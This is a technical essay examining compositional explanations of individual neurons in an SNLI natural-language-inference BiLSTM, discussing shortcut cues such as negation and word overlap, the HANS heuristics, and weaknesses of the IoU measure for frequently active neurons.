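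The trick produces these words, but they can also appear without it. If the caption says that a man is running to catch a bus, a hypothesis that repeats this is entailed even though it contains "to". Unit 302's formula contains no concept about the premise, so it doesn't distinguish a purpose the premise already states from one the hypothesis adds.

It also misses the third pair, which has "towards" and "his" where the formula has "to" and "their", even though the neuron was strongly on for that pair. As with unit 870, the missed example means the same as the ones the formula covers, which suggests that the formula lists words that accompany what the neuron responds to.

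Unit 302's weights mostly count against entailment, which the label "neutral" doesn't show. At an activation of 33.80, the unit multiplies the ratio of neutral to entailment by about 18, but the ratio of neutral to contradiction by only 2.6. This is reasonable, because a destination that the premise doesn't mention makes entailment very unlikely, while it could still contradict the premise.

Unit 8 is similar and also favours neutral over entailment. Its formula, also in the appendix to the paper by Mu and Andreas, covers hypotheses that contain "for", "to", "tall" or "their" but not "next". "Tall" is one of the adjectives that Gururangan and colleagues had tied to neutral, and it appears in one of the neuron's example pairs, where a man doing tricks on a skateboard becomes "a tall human doing tricks". In another, a guy on inline skates is trying to impress his girlfriend. In the third, a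 man gestures with a stick. The hypothesis contains none of the formula's words, but it adds that he gestures "joyously", which the caption didn't report.

### "Not" in neurons that favour opposite labels

Gururangan and colleagues tied negation to contradiction, and unit 386 seems to fit that pattern. Its formula contains "not", "no" and "only", and its highest class weight is for contradiction. In one of its example pairs, the premise describes a boy holding up two newspapers and the hypothesis is "a boy is not holding anything". But units 362 and 941 also have hyp:not in their formulas, and both favour entailment.

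The word "not" can point to contradiction or entailment, depending on what follows it and on the premise. A writer can use it to deny what the photo shows, which makes the caption false, or to deny the opposite, which makes it true. Mu and Andreas give an SNLI example of the second use for unit 941, in which two people are sitting in a station and the hypothesis says that a couple of people are "inside and not standing". Different neurons might respond to the two uses.

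Another possible explanation is that "not" has little to do with some of these neurons. The search can add a concept to a formula with OR even if it raises the score only slightly. It added hyp:not to unit 362's formula last, when the score was at most 0.188. At that score, adding "not" would have improved the formula even if the neuron had been off for five of every six newly covered pairs.

Unit 362's example pairs in Mu and Andreas contain no negation. In the strongest, a man and a woman are walking on the street, and the hypothesis is "there are at least two people in the picture". Another hypothesis, for a group with guitars, also begins with "there are" and mentions several people making music. The third, for three women kicking their feet in the water from a wharf, is "more than one person is touching a liquid", which has none of the formula's five words. All three hypotheses restate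 the scene in vague terms, and vague statements are unlikely to be false. This formula also traces back to the worked example, whose true caption, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of its words, "there" and "outdoors".

Such an accident is less likely for unit 941, because "not" is the second concept in its formula. This suggests that the search added "not" early, when the competing concepts offered the largest gains. The station pair doesn't settle the question, because its hypothesis contains both "inside" and "not".

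For another neuron in the same appendix, the words in the formula are a misleading guide to what activates it most. The neuron favours contradiction, and its formula includes "nobody", "sitting" and "cat", all plausible cues for that label. But all three example hypotheses describe people swimming: in the ocean at noon, in a pool, and in a lake while the premise has a man playing ice hockey. "Swimming" isn't in the formula, which matches these pairs through another of its words, "in".

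### Whether the model relies on these neurons

A neuron can strongly favour a label that the model does not choose. Unit 386 had an activation of 25.10 on a pair in which a woman walks past a store at night and the hypothesis calls the store a pharmacy. This multiplied the ratio of contradiction to neutral by about 3.2. But the same pair is the strongest example for unit 257, whose class weights are 0.052 for neutral and 0.003 for contradiction. Its activation of 30.76 multiplied the ratio of neutral to contradiction by about 4.5, which more than cancelled the effect of unit 386. The model correctly answered "neutral".

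Both neurons were also on for a long caption about a man in white socks. In the hypothesis, the socks are blue. The two neurons' effects almost exactly cancel here, and the model again correctly answered "contradiction", so other neurons must have determined the answer. Because 1,024 neurons contribute to each score, we can't tell from one neuron's contribution alone, even a large one, what the model would have answered without it.

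Other neurons may also have a similar effect to unit 15. The appendix includes one whose formula requires a singular noun in the premise and excludes hypotheses with "sleeping", "sitting", "eating" or "wearing". Its weight for contradiction is negative, and its weights for the other two labels are positive. When "sleeping" appears in a hypothesis, unit 15 tends to switch on and raise the contradiction score, while this neuron tends to switch off and stop lowering it. Removing unit 15 would leave the second effect in place, so the model could rely heavily on the word "sleeping" without relying much on any one neuron.

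The example pairs don't help to separate a shortcut from real inference either, because both lead to the same answer wherever the cue agrees with the correct label. Mu and Andreas print 16 pairs for units 8, 15, 302, 362, 386 and 870. The model labelled all 16 correctly, including four for which the formula is false.

To test directly whether the model relies on a neuron, one could set that neuron's activation to zero, recompute the three probabilities for every pair, and count the predicted labels that change. This would take little compute, since only the softmax step comes after the last hidden layer. Mu and Andreas edited sentences instead, for example by adding "nobody" to a hypothesis. That tests whether the model relies on the *word*, but the new word changes the input to every neuron in the layer, so a changed answer can't be attributed to unit 39 alone. They also warn against taking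 the formulas as "causal proof that a model is encoding a concept".

The paper's stronger claim, that many simple shortcuts are "reified as individual features", is fair for "nobody" if it means that one neuron follows the word fairly closely and favours the label associated with it. The formulas are weaker evidence for this claim about "man" and "not". Unit 870 may be tracking a real mismatch between the sentences, and "not" may be in unit 362's formula only because including it matched a few more of the unit's activations.

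## Neurons that fire on word overlap between the two sentences

Word overlap depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, whereas a reader can check for a word such as "nobody" in the hypothesis alone. Overlap is therefore harder to find with tools that examine one word at a time.

### Why a heatmap of words cannot show overlap

People often look for shortcuts with a heatmap, which colours each word of an input by how much it influenced the model's answer. A good heatmap would make it easy to see if a model relied on the word "nobody", for example. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, explain why heatmaps fail to reveal the overlap shortcut on HANS, the test set that targets it. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so even a perfect heatmap would highlight every word without showing that the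 words mattered because they matched.

They highlighted words in the training data instead. When a BERT model wrongly labelled a HANS pair as entailment, they retrieved the training pairs that had most influenced the answer and highlighted the words that seemed responsible. Training hypotheses usually contain some words that the premise lacks, so highlights on shared words are informative. The top word was shared in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the version of the method, compared with 17% for a random baseline. The best versions retrieved training pairs by their similarity to the test pair, which may have inflated their scores. Pairs that resemble a high-overlap pair may have high overlap themselves, and then almost any highlighted word would be shared.

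A formula can include word overlap directly because overlap-75%, like hyp:nobody, is either true or false of a sentence pair. Someone must first add overlap-75% to the list of concepts, though. The method of Pezeshkpour and colleagues needs no such list, but it needs test pairs on which the shortcut fails and a person who can recognise the pattern in the highlights.

### Unit 99 and its two example pairs

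Mu and Andreas describe unit 99 as a "high overlap" neuron. It favours entailment, and its formula has an IoU score of 0.118:

(overlap-75% AND NOT hyp:JJ AND NOT pre:people) OR pre:basket OR pre:tv

Excluding adjectives (JJ) makes sense because writers often produced a neutral hypothesis by copying the caption and adding an adjective, so a near-copy without one is more likely to be an entailment. "Basket" and "tv" are probably accidents, because when the score is this low, adding a term with OR can raise it even if most of the pairs the term adds are wrong.

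The two example pairs are useful for checking what the threshold means. Counting the full stop as a word, the first works out as follows:

- Premise: A girl in a pumpkin dress sitting at a table. (9 distinct words)
- Hypothesis: There is a girl in a pumpkin dress sitting at a table. (11 distinct words)
- Words in both: 9. Words in either: 11. Word overlap: 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82.

This is above 75%, the hypothesis has no adjective, and the premise doesn't mention people, so the formula is true. In the second pair, the hypothesis has a spelling mistake:

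- Premise: A woman in a light blue jacket is riding a bike. (10 distinct words)
- Hypothesis: A women in a jacket riding a bike. (7 distinct words)
- Words in both: 6. Words in either: 11. Word overlap: 6 ÷ 11 = 0.55.

The formula is false here, yet the neuron's activation was 19.13, slightly higher than the 17.84 for the pumpkin dress. Leaving out the full stop lowers the two figures to 0.80 and 0.50 but changes neither result. Correcting "women" to "woman" raises the second only to 0.70.

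One possible reason is that the program measured overlap differently from the paper's definition. If it divided the shared words by the words of the hypothesis alone, the jacket pair would score 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, and the pumpkin pair would stay at 0.82, so both would pass. The NLI code, which Mu and Andreas released separately from the vision code, would show how the program measured overlap.

A simpler explanation is that the neuron responds to something close to overlap, with no sharp boundary at 75%. The network subtracts one sentence encoding from the other rather than counting words, and for two identical sentences all 512 differences would be zero. Later layers can therefore detect that two encodings are close, and "woman" and "women" probably have similar encodings even though they count as different words. The low IoU score also makes a mismatch like this unsurprising. If the formula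 and the neuron cover equal numbers of pairs, the formula is true for only about 21% of the pairs where the neuron is on.

### Near-copies that point away from entailment

High overlap does not always count towards entailment in this network. Unit 257, which favours neutral, has its lowest class weight (−0.041) for entailment. Its formula, with an IoU score of 0.218, is

(((hyp:their OR overlap-75%) AND hyp:IN) OR hyp:friend) AND hyp:.

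The last concept is the full stop, and IN stands mainly for prepositions. In all three example pairs that Mu and Andreas give for this neuron, the hypothesis repeats a caption almost word for word:

| What differs in the hypothesis | Words in both | Words in either | Word overlap | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The store that a woman walks past is now a pharmacy | 10 | 13 | 0.77 | neutral |
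| A man's white socks are now blue | 28 | 29 | 0.97 | contradiction |
| A man standing in coconuts is now "sad" | 12 | 13 | 0.92 | neutral |

A single changed or added word decides the label in each of the three pairs, and the model got all three right. Unit 257 multiplied the ratio of neutral to entailment by about 15 on the coconut pair, and unit 99 divided it by about 3.6 on the pumpkin pair.

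In the socks pair, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, including "blue", which the caption uses for the man's shirt. A model that took the overlap shortcut and answered "entailment" whenever this happened would get the pair wrong. This network correctly chose contradiction, so it must use overlap more flexibly than that, at least on sentences like those it learned from.

Unit 386, which favours contradiction, also has "hyp:IN AND overlap-75%" in its formula. Three neurons therefore share the same overlap threshold, but each favours a different label. All three formulas are true of the pumpkin pair, because its hypothesis contains prepositions and ends in a full stop. Mu and Andreas don't report whether units 257 and 386 actually fired for that pair.

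Perhaps these two neurons respond to a near-copy with a meaningful change, while unit 99 responds to a near-copy without one. The concepts can't express this difference because the top threshold treats an overlap of 0.77 the same as a perfect copy. An easy test would be to give the network a caption as both premise and hypothesis, then change one word of the hypothesis at a time and see which of the three neurons switch on.

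### Neurons that fire when few words match

Overlap appears more often with a NOT in front of it. When Mu and Andreas allowed only one concept, overlap-75% was the best label for four neurons. With three concepts, at least twelve neurons had a formula that required overlap to be *at or below* one of the thresholds. Five such neurons have these formulas at length 5:

| Unit | Formula in words | IoU score | Entailment weight | Neutral weight | Contradiction weight |
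|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overlap of at most 50%; a singular noun in the premise; no "outside", "near" or basic-form verb in the hypothesis | 0.355 | −0.027 | −0.018 | 0.027 |
| 6 | Overlap of at most 25%, a singular noun in the premise, and neither "people" nor the "there" of "there is" in the hypothesis; or else "tall" in the hypothesis | 0.239 | −0.063 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| 70 | Overlap of at most 75%, with "in", "nobody" or "sitting" in the hypothesis; or else "cat" in the hypothesis | 0.164 | −0.095 | −0.019 | 0.051 |
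| 71 | Overlap of at most 75%; a singular noun in the premise; no "to", "for" or "outdoors" in the hypothesis | 0.366 | 0.005 | −0.049 | 0.022 |
| 270 | Overlap of at most 50%; a word such as "a" or "the" in the hypothesis, but no "outside", "has" or "near" | 0.315 | −0.060 | −0.011 | 0.030 |

Four of these neurons favour contradiction, and unit 6 favours neutral. In their strongest examples, the writers made a false caption by describing a completely different scene, which is why low overlap is a useful clue. For unit 0, the first sentence describes a woman in a long-sleeved shirt and a hairnet, and the second describes a woman who is "naked and alone in the bathroom". The sentences share 4 of 18 distinct words, an overlap of 0.22. For unit 270, the first sentence describes people preparing market stalls, and the second reads "two men sit in a truck", with no words in common.

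Low overlap alone is a poor reason to rule out entailment, because writers also changed most of the words when they restated a scene in vague terms. In the example that SNLI's writers saw, "There are animals outdoors" is true of two dogs running through a field, but the overlap is 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18. Four of the five formulas account for this by excluding hypotheses that contain certain words: "outside" and "near" for units 0 and 270, "there" for unit 6, and "outdoors" for unit 71. The same words make up most of the formula for unit 362, which favours entailment. With these exclusions, the formulas amount to a fairly sensible rule, which is to doubt entailment when few words match and the hypothesis doesn't use the usual words for a vague restatement.

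Unit 6 also shows how the rule can fail. The premise is "a girl prepares herself for the swim meet", and the hypothesis is "the girl has swam before". The correct label is entailment, but the model answered "neutral". The sentences share 3 of 12 words, exactly 25%, so the pair just meets the formula's condition that overlap be no more than 25%. The neuron's activation of 25.25 multiplied the ratio of neutral to entailment by about 8.6. Other neurons also contribute, so this doesn't prove that unit 6 caused the mistake, but a model that treated low word overlap as evidence against entailment would be expected to make it.

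Overlap is probably a minor part of the description for unit 71. Its weights mostly count against neutral, and its formula excludes "to" and "for", which introduce purposes and destinations in neutral hypotheses. In one of its examples, the premise describes a boy holding a toy and the hypothesis describes a boy "lighting things on fire". There, the unit multiplied the ratio of contradiction to neutral by about 13, but the ratio of contradiction to entailment by less than 2. The three strongest examples for unit 70 all describe swimming, and the overlap condition in its formula may only remove near-copies that happen to contain "in".

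### How these neurons compare with the HANS rules

Of the neurons that Mu and Andreas illustrate, Unit 99 most closely matches the lexical overlap rule from HANS. Unit 284 also favours entailment and has overlap-25% in its formula, but its weights for entailment and neutral are close (0.033 and 0.022). Units 257 and 386 contradict the rule.

The low-overlap neurons are more like the reverse heuristic, in which few shared words count against entailment. HANS can't test for this because all of its hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise. A network could rely heavily on low overlap as a sign of contradiction without lowering its HANS score.

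When the premise is long, the four thresholds can fail to capture even the lexical overlap rule. The caption about the man in white socks has 29 distinct words, counting punctuation. If the hypothesis were "A man walking.", all four of its words would be in the caption, but the overlap would be only 4 ÷ 29, or 0.14. The HANS rule would give "entailment", but the pair would satisfy the formula for unit 6, which counts against entailment.

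Finer thresholds wouldn't help with the subsequence and constituent rules, which depend on how the words are arranged. For the subsequence rule, take the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and two possible hypotheses:

- "The actor danced" is an unbroken stretch of the premise, but it doesn't follow.
- "The doctor danced" is not an unbroken stretch, but it does follow.

Both hypotheses have the same overlap with the premise, so no threshold can separate them. A formula could do so only by naming "doctor" or "actor", which would be useless for sentences about anyone else. The constituent rule has the same problem. In "If the artist slept, the actor ran", "the artist slept" is a grammatical unit and "the artist ran" is not, but both have the same overlap with the premise.

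Two sentences can also overlap completely but differ in meaning. In one pair from Hugging Face's *hans testset*, an online copy of the HANS data, the premise is "The professor recognized the secretaries" and the hypothesis is "The secretaries recognized the professor". The overlap is 100%, so all four concepts are true, as they would be if the hypothesis were an exact copy of the premise. The network processes words in order, so it could encode the reversed sentence and the exact copy differently. But if a neuron responded to that difference, the search would have no concept to describe it.

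Adding three yes-or-no concepts would fix this without changing the search: whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, whether it contains them as an unbroken stretch, and whether that stretch is a grammatical unit. A short program could check the first two. The third requires grammatical structure, which the HANS data include and an automatic parser could supply for SNLI. If one of these concepts replaced overlap-75% in the formula for unit 99 and raised the formula's score well above 0.118, that would be much better evidence that a single neuron follows a HANS rule.

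## A high score without an explanation: unit 473 and the limits of the measure

Unit 473 has an IoU score of 0.586, the highest of the seven NLI neurons that Mu and Andreas illustrate in the main text of their paper. They label it "unclear" all the same, and use it as their example of a neuron that the available concepts don't explain well. Its formula is

(pre:NN OR pre:NNS) AND NOT hyp:sleeping AND NOT hyp:alone AND NOT hyp:nobody

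NN and NNS are the tags for singular and plural nouns, so the formula is true whenever the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis contains none of three fairly uncommon words. Almost every photo caption contains a noun, so the formula covers almost the whole probing dataset, and knowing that it is true of a pair tells a reader very little about that pair. Unit 39, whose formula reduces to the word "nobody", has a far better explanation but a lower score, 0.465.

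The two example pairs for unit 473 don't help much to explain it. One is the pair with the gentleman who gestures "joyously", which also activates unit 8, and the model predicted "neutral". In the other, the premise describes a man in a uniform diving in a game, the hypothesis is "a person in a uniform does something", and the model predicted "entailment". The activation was about 30 for both. The pairs seem to have little in common except that neither hypothesis contradicts its premise.

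### The score of a formula that is always true

If a formula is true of every input, the intersection is the set of inputs where the neuron is on and the union is the whole dataset, so the IoU score equals the neuron's firing rate. A neuron that is on for 58.6% of the pairs would therefore score 0.586 with a formula that doesn't distinguish between any of them.

The same reasoning works for any concept that has nothing to do with the neuron. Let p be the firing rate and q the share of inputs where the concept is true. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on a share pq of the inputs, and

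IoU = pq ÷ (p + q − pq) = 1 ÷ (1/p + 1/q − 1)

The second form makes it easy to see that the score rises with both p and q. Two cases with 10,000 pairs give an idea of the range:

- A neuron is on for 6,000 pairs and an unrelated concept is true of 9,000. They coincide on 5,400 pairs by chance, the union is 9,600, and the score is 0.56.
- A neuron is on for 100 pairs and an unrelated word occurs in 50. They coincide on half a pair on average, the union is about 149.5, and the score is 0.003.

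Unit 39 is closer to the second case. "Nobody" is so rare in SNLI that the neuron is probably on for about a hundred pairs or fewer, although that would put it below the 5% minimum that Mu and Andreas set. Chance would then account for less than a hundredth of its 0.465 score. Even if the neuron were on for the minimum of 500 pairs and its formula were true of 233, the fewest that would allow a score of 0.465, chance would give only about 0.016. By contrast, chance could account for most of unit 473's score.

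This problem hardly arises in the image network. Every unit there is on at 0.5% of locations, so an always-true formula scores 0.005, and even the "bullring" label scores ten times higher, at 0.05. In the NLI network, an always-true formula would score at least 0.05 for every neuron that meets the 5% minimum. That is above the 0.04 threshold that Bau and colleagues set for calling an image unit a detector.

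The best single labels in the NLI network look very much like the result of this effect. For 31 of the roughly 76 neurons, the label is a singular noun in the premise or hypothesis. Another 17 have labels for prepositions, -ing verbs, the full stop or words such as "a" and "the", which brings the total to 48. A frequently active neuron would probably get a label of this kind whatever it responded to, though some of the labels may describe what the neurons actually detect. Prepositions, for instance, often introduce the added details that make a hypothesis neutral.

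A rare cue word can't score as high as such labels, even if the neuron is on whenever the word appears. Suppose a neuron is on for half of the pairs, including every pair whose hypothesis contains a certain word, and 2% of the hypotheses contain that word. The word's score is 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 0.04. An unrelated concept that is true of 85% of the pairs would score 0.46.

### What unit 473 may respond to

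Mu and Andreas don't report firing rates, but the score itself narrows down the rate for unit 473. Suppose that its formula is true of 96% of the pairs, which is a guess based on how common nouns are in captions. The neuron must then be on for at least 0.586 × 96%, or 56%, because an IoU score can't exceed the smaller of the two shares divided by the larger. The firing rate is probably not much above 59% either, since otherwise some simpler formula that was true of nearly every pair would have scored higher. A rate of 57.5% gives these counts:

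| | Neuron on | Neuron off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula true | 5,672 | 3,928 | 9,600 |
| Formula false | 78 | 322 | 400 |
| Total | 5,750 | 4,250 | 10,000 |

On these figures an always-true formula would score 0.575. The noun and the three excluded words together add only 0.011.

The formula does carry some information about the neuron, though. The neuron is on for 59% of the pairs where the formula is true and for about 20% of those where it is false, so the exclusions pick out pairs that tend to switch it off. Two of the excluded words, "sleeping" and "nobody", are the strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI. The class weights also fit this, at 0.020 for entailment, 0.016 for neutral and −0.050 for contradiction. On the pair with the joyous gentleman, the neuron multiplied the ratio of neutral to contradiction by about 8.

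Perhaps unit 473 is on for most pairs that aren't contradictions and off for many that are. Entailment and neutral pairs make up about two thirds of the data, which is fairly close to the estimated firing rate. The list of concepts contains only words, tags and word overlap, so the search would have had to approximate "not a contradiction" by excluding a few cue words. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by adding each pair's correct label to the list of concepts and seeing how well the label scores.

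### Two sanity tests for 18 measures

IoU is one of many measures researchers use to judge a description of a neuron. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) apply two sanity tests to 18 of these measures, drawn partly from 19 earlier studies. They start with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary neuron that activates for pets.

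Recall is the share of the neuron's "on" inputs that the description covers. "Animal" covers all three pets, so its recall is 1, the same as for "pet", even though it is too broad. Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the description for which the neuron is on. "Dog" has a precision of 1, even though it is too narrow. IoU penalizes both faults, with a score of 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

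The two tests apply this idea to any concept with known labels:

- In the missing-labels test, the experimenter takes a concept that describes the neuron well and deletes half of its positive labels at random. The description is now too narrow, so its score should fall.
- In the extra-labels test, the experimenter adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many. The description is now too broad, and again its score should fall.

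A fall counts if it is larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on neurons and similar units in vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A measure passes if its score falls for more than 90% of the neurons in every version. For the real networks, these are some of the results:

| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
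|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The five measures that passed were IoU, the F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1 score always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU, because it equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU).

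Most of the failures come from neurons that are rarely on. If a neuron is on for 0.1% of inputs and has a perfect description, randomly doubling the number of positive labels halves the IoU score but lowers accuracy by only 0.001, because the description is still right about nearly all the inputs where the neuron is off. The tests also cast doubt on the common practice of checking descriptions by having people look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues class both this check and the human check in Network Dissection as forms of recall.

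### Why passing the tests does not make neurons comparable

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable. Each test scores a good description and a damaged version of it on the same neuron, so IoU can pass them all and still give misleading comparisons between neurons. Although a perfect description scores 1 at any firing rate, a worthless one can score 0.05 for one neuron and 0.6 for another that fires more often.

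The tests also largely left out frequently active neurons. The simulated neurons had firing rates of up to 49.9%, because a concept's labels can't be doubled if it is already true of more than half the inputs. For real neurons, the usual procedure with measures such as IoU was to count a fixed top share of each neuron's activations as on, which removes the differences in firing rate that cause the problem in the NLI network.

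When a neuron is frequently active, random labels can improve the score of even a fairly good description. Suppose a neuron is on for 60 of 100 pairs, and a concept is true of 30 of those 60 and of none of the others. The concept's score is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.50. Adding labels to 30 of the remaining 70 pairs at random would cover about 13 pairs where the neuron is on and 17 where it is off. The intersection would grow to 43, the union to 77, and the score to 0.56. Random labels raise the score when, among the inputs that the description doesn't yet cover, the ratio of "on" to "off" is higher than the current score. Here that ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Oikarinen and colleagues give this condition in their appendix, and it is the same as the condition for adding a concept with OR.

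Pearson correlation would avoid the problem, because its expected value is zero for an unrelated concept at any firing rate. It also did best when Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures on neurons whose function they knew, mostly from the final layers of networks. They rated each measure on how consistently it scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation got 0.88 and IoU 0.81. Oikarinen and colleagues think IoU loses information because it reduces activations to on or off.

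Even when activations are reduced to on or off, correlation ranks the two NLI neurons more sensibly than IoU does. For the counts in the table above, the correlation between unit 473 and its formula is about 0.16. For a neuron that is on as rarely as unit 39, an IoU score of 0.465 implies a correlation of at least about 0.6. Any comparison of IoU scores across the NLI neurons, including Mu and Andreas's comparison with the model's accuracy, mixes differences in formula quality with differences in firing rate.

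### Scoring a formula on new pairs

The search can also fit chance patterns in the data. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a description on data that was not used to find it. Mu and Andreas used the same 10,000 pairs to find and test their descriptions.

How much this matters depends on the length of the formula. In the image network, the average score rose from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for ten, and longer formulas added little. In the NLI network, the scores were still rising past length 30. Some of that rise may be real, because a formula needs many words to describe a neuron that responds to a broad idea such as being in water, but scores would also rise steadily if the added words matched by luck.

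Suppose a neuron is on for 10% of the pairs, its formula has a score of 0.12, and an unrelated word occurs in ten pairs that the formula doesn't cover. On average, the neuron will be on for one of the ten. One hit and nine misses give a ratio of 0.11, slightly too low for adding the word with OR to raise the score. Two hits give a ratio of 0.25, which does raise it. The chance of two or more hits is about 26%, so roughly a quarter of such words would improve the formula by luck alone. The search chooses from 4,000 word concepts and takes the most useful ones at every step. On new pairs, the lucky words would average about one hit in ten and slightly lower the score.

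Searching for formulas on half of the validation pairs and scoring them on the other half would show which gains were due to chance. Excluding captions with "hair" from unit 39's formula would probably no longer improve its score, and neither would including "basket" and "tv" in unit 99's. But this test would not correct for a high firing rate. Unit 473's score would probably stay about the same, because new SNLI pairs would contain about as many nouns and activate the neuron about as often.

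### Searching for the best formula instead of a good one

Beam search might also have missed a better formula for unit 473. La Rosa and Gilpin found a way to guarantee the best one, among formulas that grow by one concept at a time, without scoring them all:

1. For each concept, count the hits (where the neuron is also on) and the extras (where it is off).
2. Use these counts to work out two limits for each unfinished formula: a ceiling that no extension of it can exceed, and a floor that it is sure to reach.
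3. Discard every formula whose ceiling is below the highest floor found so far.
4. Extend the formula with the highest ceiling, compute the limits for the new formulas, and repeat until none are left to examine.

The ceiling is never too low, so step 3 can't discard the best formula. The hard part is making the limits tight enough to discard most of the others. If one concept has 30 hits and another has 20, joining them with OR gives between 30 and 50 hits, depending on how much they overlap, and exactly 50 if no input has both labels.

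On the Broden images, the algorithm estimated limits on the scores of about 100 million formulas per unit but had to compute the exact score of only 47 on average. It took about 96 minutes per unit, slightly less than ordinary beam search.

La Rosa and Gilpin then compared the guaranteed results with those of a beam search that kept five candidates. The formulas differed for 9% of units in ResNet-18, the image network that Mu and Andreas examined, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The loss in score was small. For the AlexNet units where the formulas differed, the average score was 0.046 with beam search and 0.049 with the optimal search. Some disagreements, including 27% of those for DenseNet-161, were ties in which both formulas had the same concepts and the same score but joined the concepts differently.

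Ties can still mislead. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests the unit is off when a ball pit is in a dining room. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it gives no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to flowers, where there are images to test it.

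All these tests used image networks. Words overlap much more than image labels do, because a hypothesis with the word "dog" also has a singular noun, and usually an article and a verb. La Rosa and Gilpin mention the 2020 NLI experiment as a case where few or no inputs have only one label, and warn that their algorithm can be slow there because the limits are so loose. Beam search probably also missed the best formula for a good share of the NLI neurons, though this is an inference. The wider beam of ten candidates would have helped somewhat. If the pattern from images holds, the best formulas would have nearly the same scores but often different words, which is a reason to be careful about reading much into any one word.

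Even an optimal search would only find the formula with the highest IoU score. Because unit 473 is on for more than half of the pairs, that formula would probably still be true of nearly every pair, so it wouldn't explain the neuron.

### Weak and strong activations

How often an NLI neuron fires depends on the activation threshold above which it counts as on. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object to the threshold used in earlier work on images. That work counted only the top 0.5% of activations as on, so a formula describes a small part of what a unit does. In their preliminary experiments, other thresholds led to different formulas, and the network also used lower activations in its decisions.

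Their method clusters a unit's non-zero activations by strength, and the lowest and highest activations in each cluster define a range. The search then runs once for each range and counts the unit as on only when its activation falls inside that range, so one unit gets several formulas. They also recommend reporting other measures alongside the IoU score, partly because longer formulas can raise it artificially. Two of these measures amount to recall and precision. On the estimated counts for unit 473, recall is 99%, but precision is 59%, barely above the firing rate of 57.5%. Reporting precision alongside the firing rate would show how little the formula adds.

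Mu and Andreas counted every activation above zero in the NLI network, so the objection that most activations go undescribed doesn't apply there. But the IoU score then counts weak and strong activations equally. In unit 473, an activation of 1 multiplies the ratio of entailment to contradiction by only 1.07, while an activation of 30 multiplies it by about 8. If most of the activations are weak, the formula mainly describes pairs on which the neuron has almost no effect.

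Splitting the activations into ranges should help with this. It would also lower the score an empty formula can get, since each range covers fewer pairs. La Rosa and colleagues analysed images, but the basic idea does not depend on them. For unit 473, one could count the neuron as on only when its activation is above, for example, 20, and check whether the remaining pairs share anything more specific than a noun in the caption.

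## Interpretability and accuracy in the vision model and the language model

A neuron with a high IoU score has a formula that closely matches when the neuron fires. Mu and Andreas tested whether a network is more accurate when such neurons are active. Their image network was slightly more accurate. The relation was stronger in the NLI network, but there accuracy was lower when these neurons were active. They concluded that the NLI neurons with the best-fitting formulas follow shortcuts.

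### How the two correlations were measured

The procedure was the same for both networks:

1. Find a neuron's best formula and record its IoU score.
2. Collect the inputs in the probing dataset on which the neuron is on.
3. Work out what share of those inputs the whole model labels correctly.
4. Repeat for every neuron, then correlate the scores with the accuracies.

The image network gives one answer per picture, so a picture presumably counts if the neuron is on anywhere in it.

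| | Image network | NLI network |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training data | ResNet-18, trained on Places365 to name the kind of place in a photograph | BiLSTM, trained on SNLI |
| Neurons | 512 | about 76 (an estimate) |
| Maximum formula length | 10 | 3 |
| Correlation (r) | 0.31 | −0.60 |
| As formulas get longer | the correlation gets stronger | the correlation gets weaker |

Squaring r gives the share of the variation in accuracy that is associated with the score, which is about 10% in the image network and 36% in the NLI network.

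Mu and Andreas report a p-value below 10⁻⁸ for the NLI network, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would have a probability below 10⁻⁸ if scores and accuracies were unrelated. A correlation of −0.60 reaches that level at about 76 neurons, which supports the estimate.

The sample is large enough to establish the sign of each correlation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.73 to −0.43 for the NLI network and from 0.23 to 0.39 for the image network. These intervals treat the neurons as independent, but neurons in the same network aren't, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

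Mu and Andreas compute the correlations of 0.31 for the image model and −0.60 for the NLI model at different formula lengths, which exaggerates the contrast. The image correlation strengthens with length and the NLI correlation weakens, so both would be closer to zero if the lengths were swapped. The paper does report this, in plots of each correlation against formula length.

### Longer formulas and polysemantic neurons in the image network

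Allowing formulas to use ten concepts instead of one raised the average IoU score in the image network by 68%. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand and judged that 88 of them (69%) responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 were polysemantic, meaning that they fired for at least some unrelated things.

| Judgement | Neurons | An example from the network |
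|---|---|---|
| One visual idea, described with related words | 50 | Vineyards, orchards and corn fields |
| One visual idea, described with unrelated words | 28 | Cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | Water or a river, but not blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | Bookcases and fire stations |

The second row shows that an odd formula can describe a sensible neuron. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the formula has to list objects that have them.

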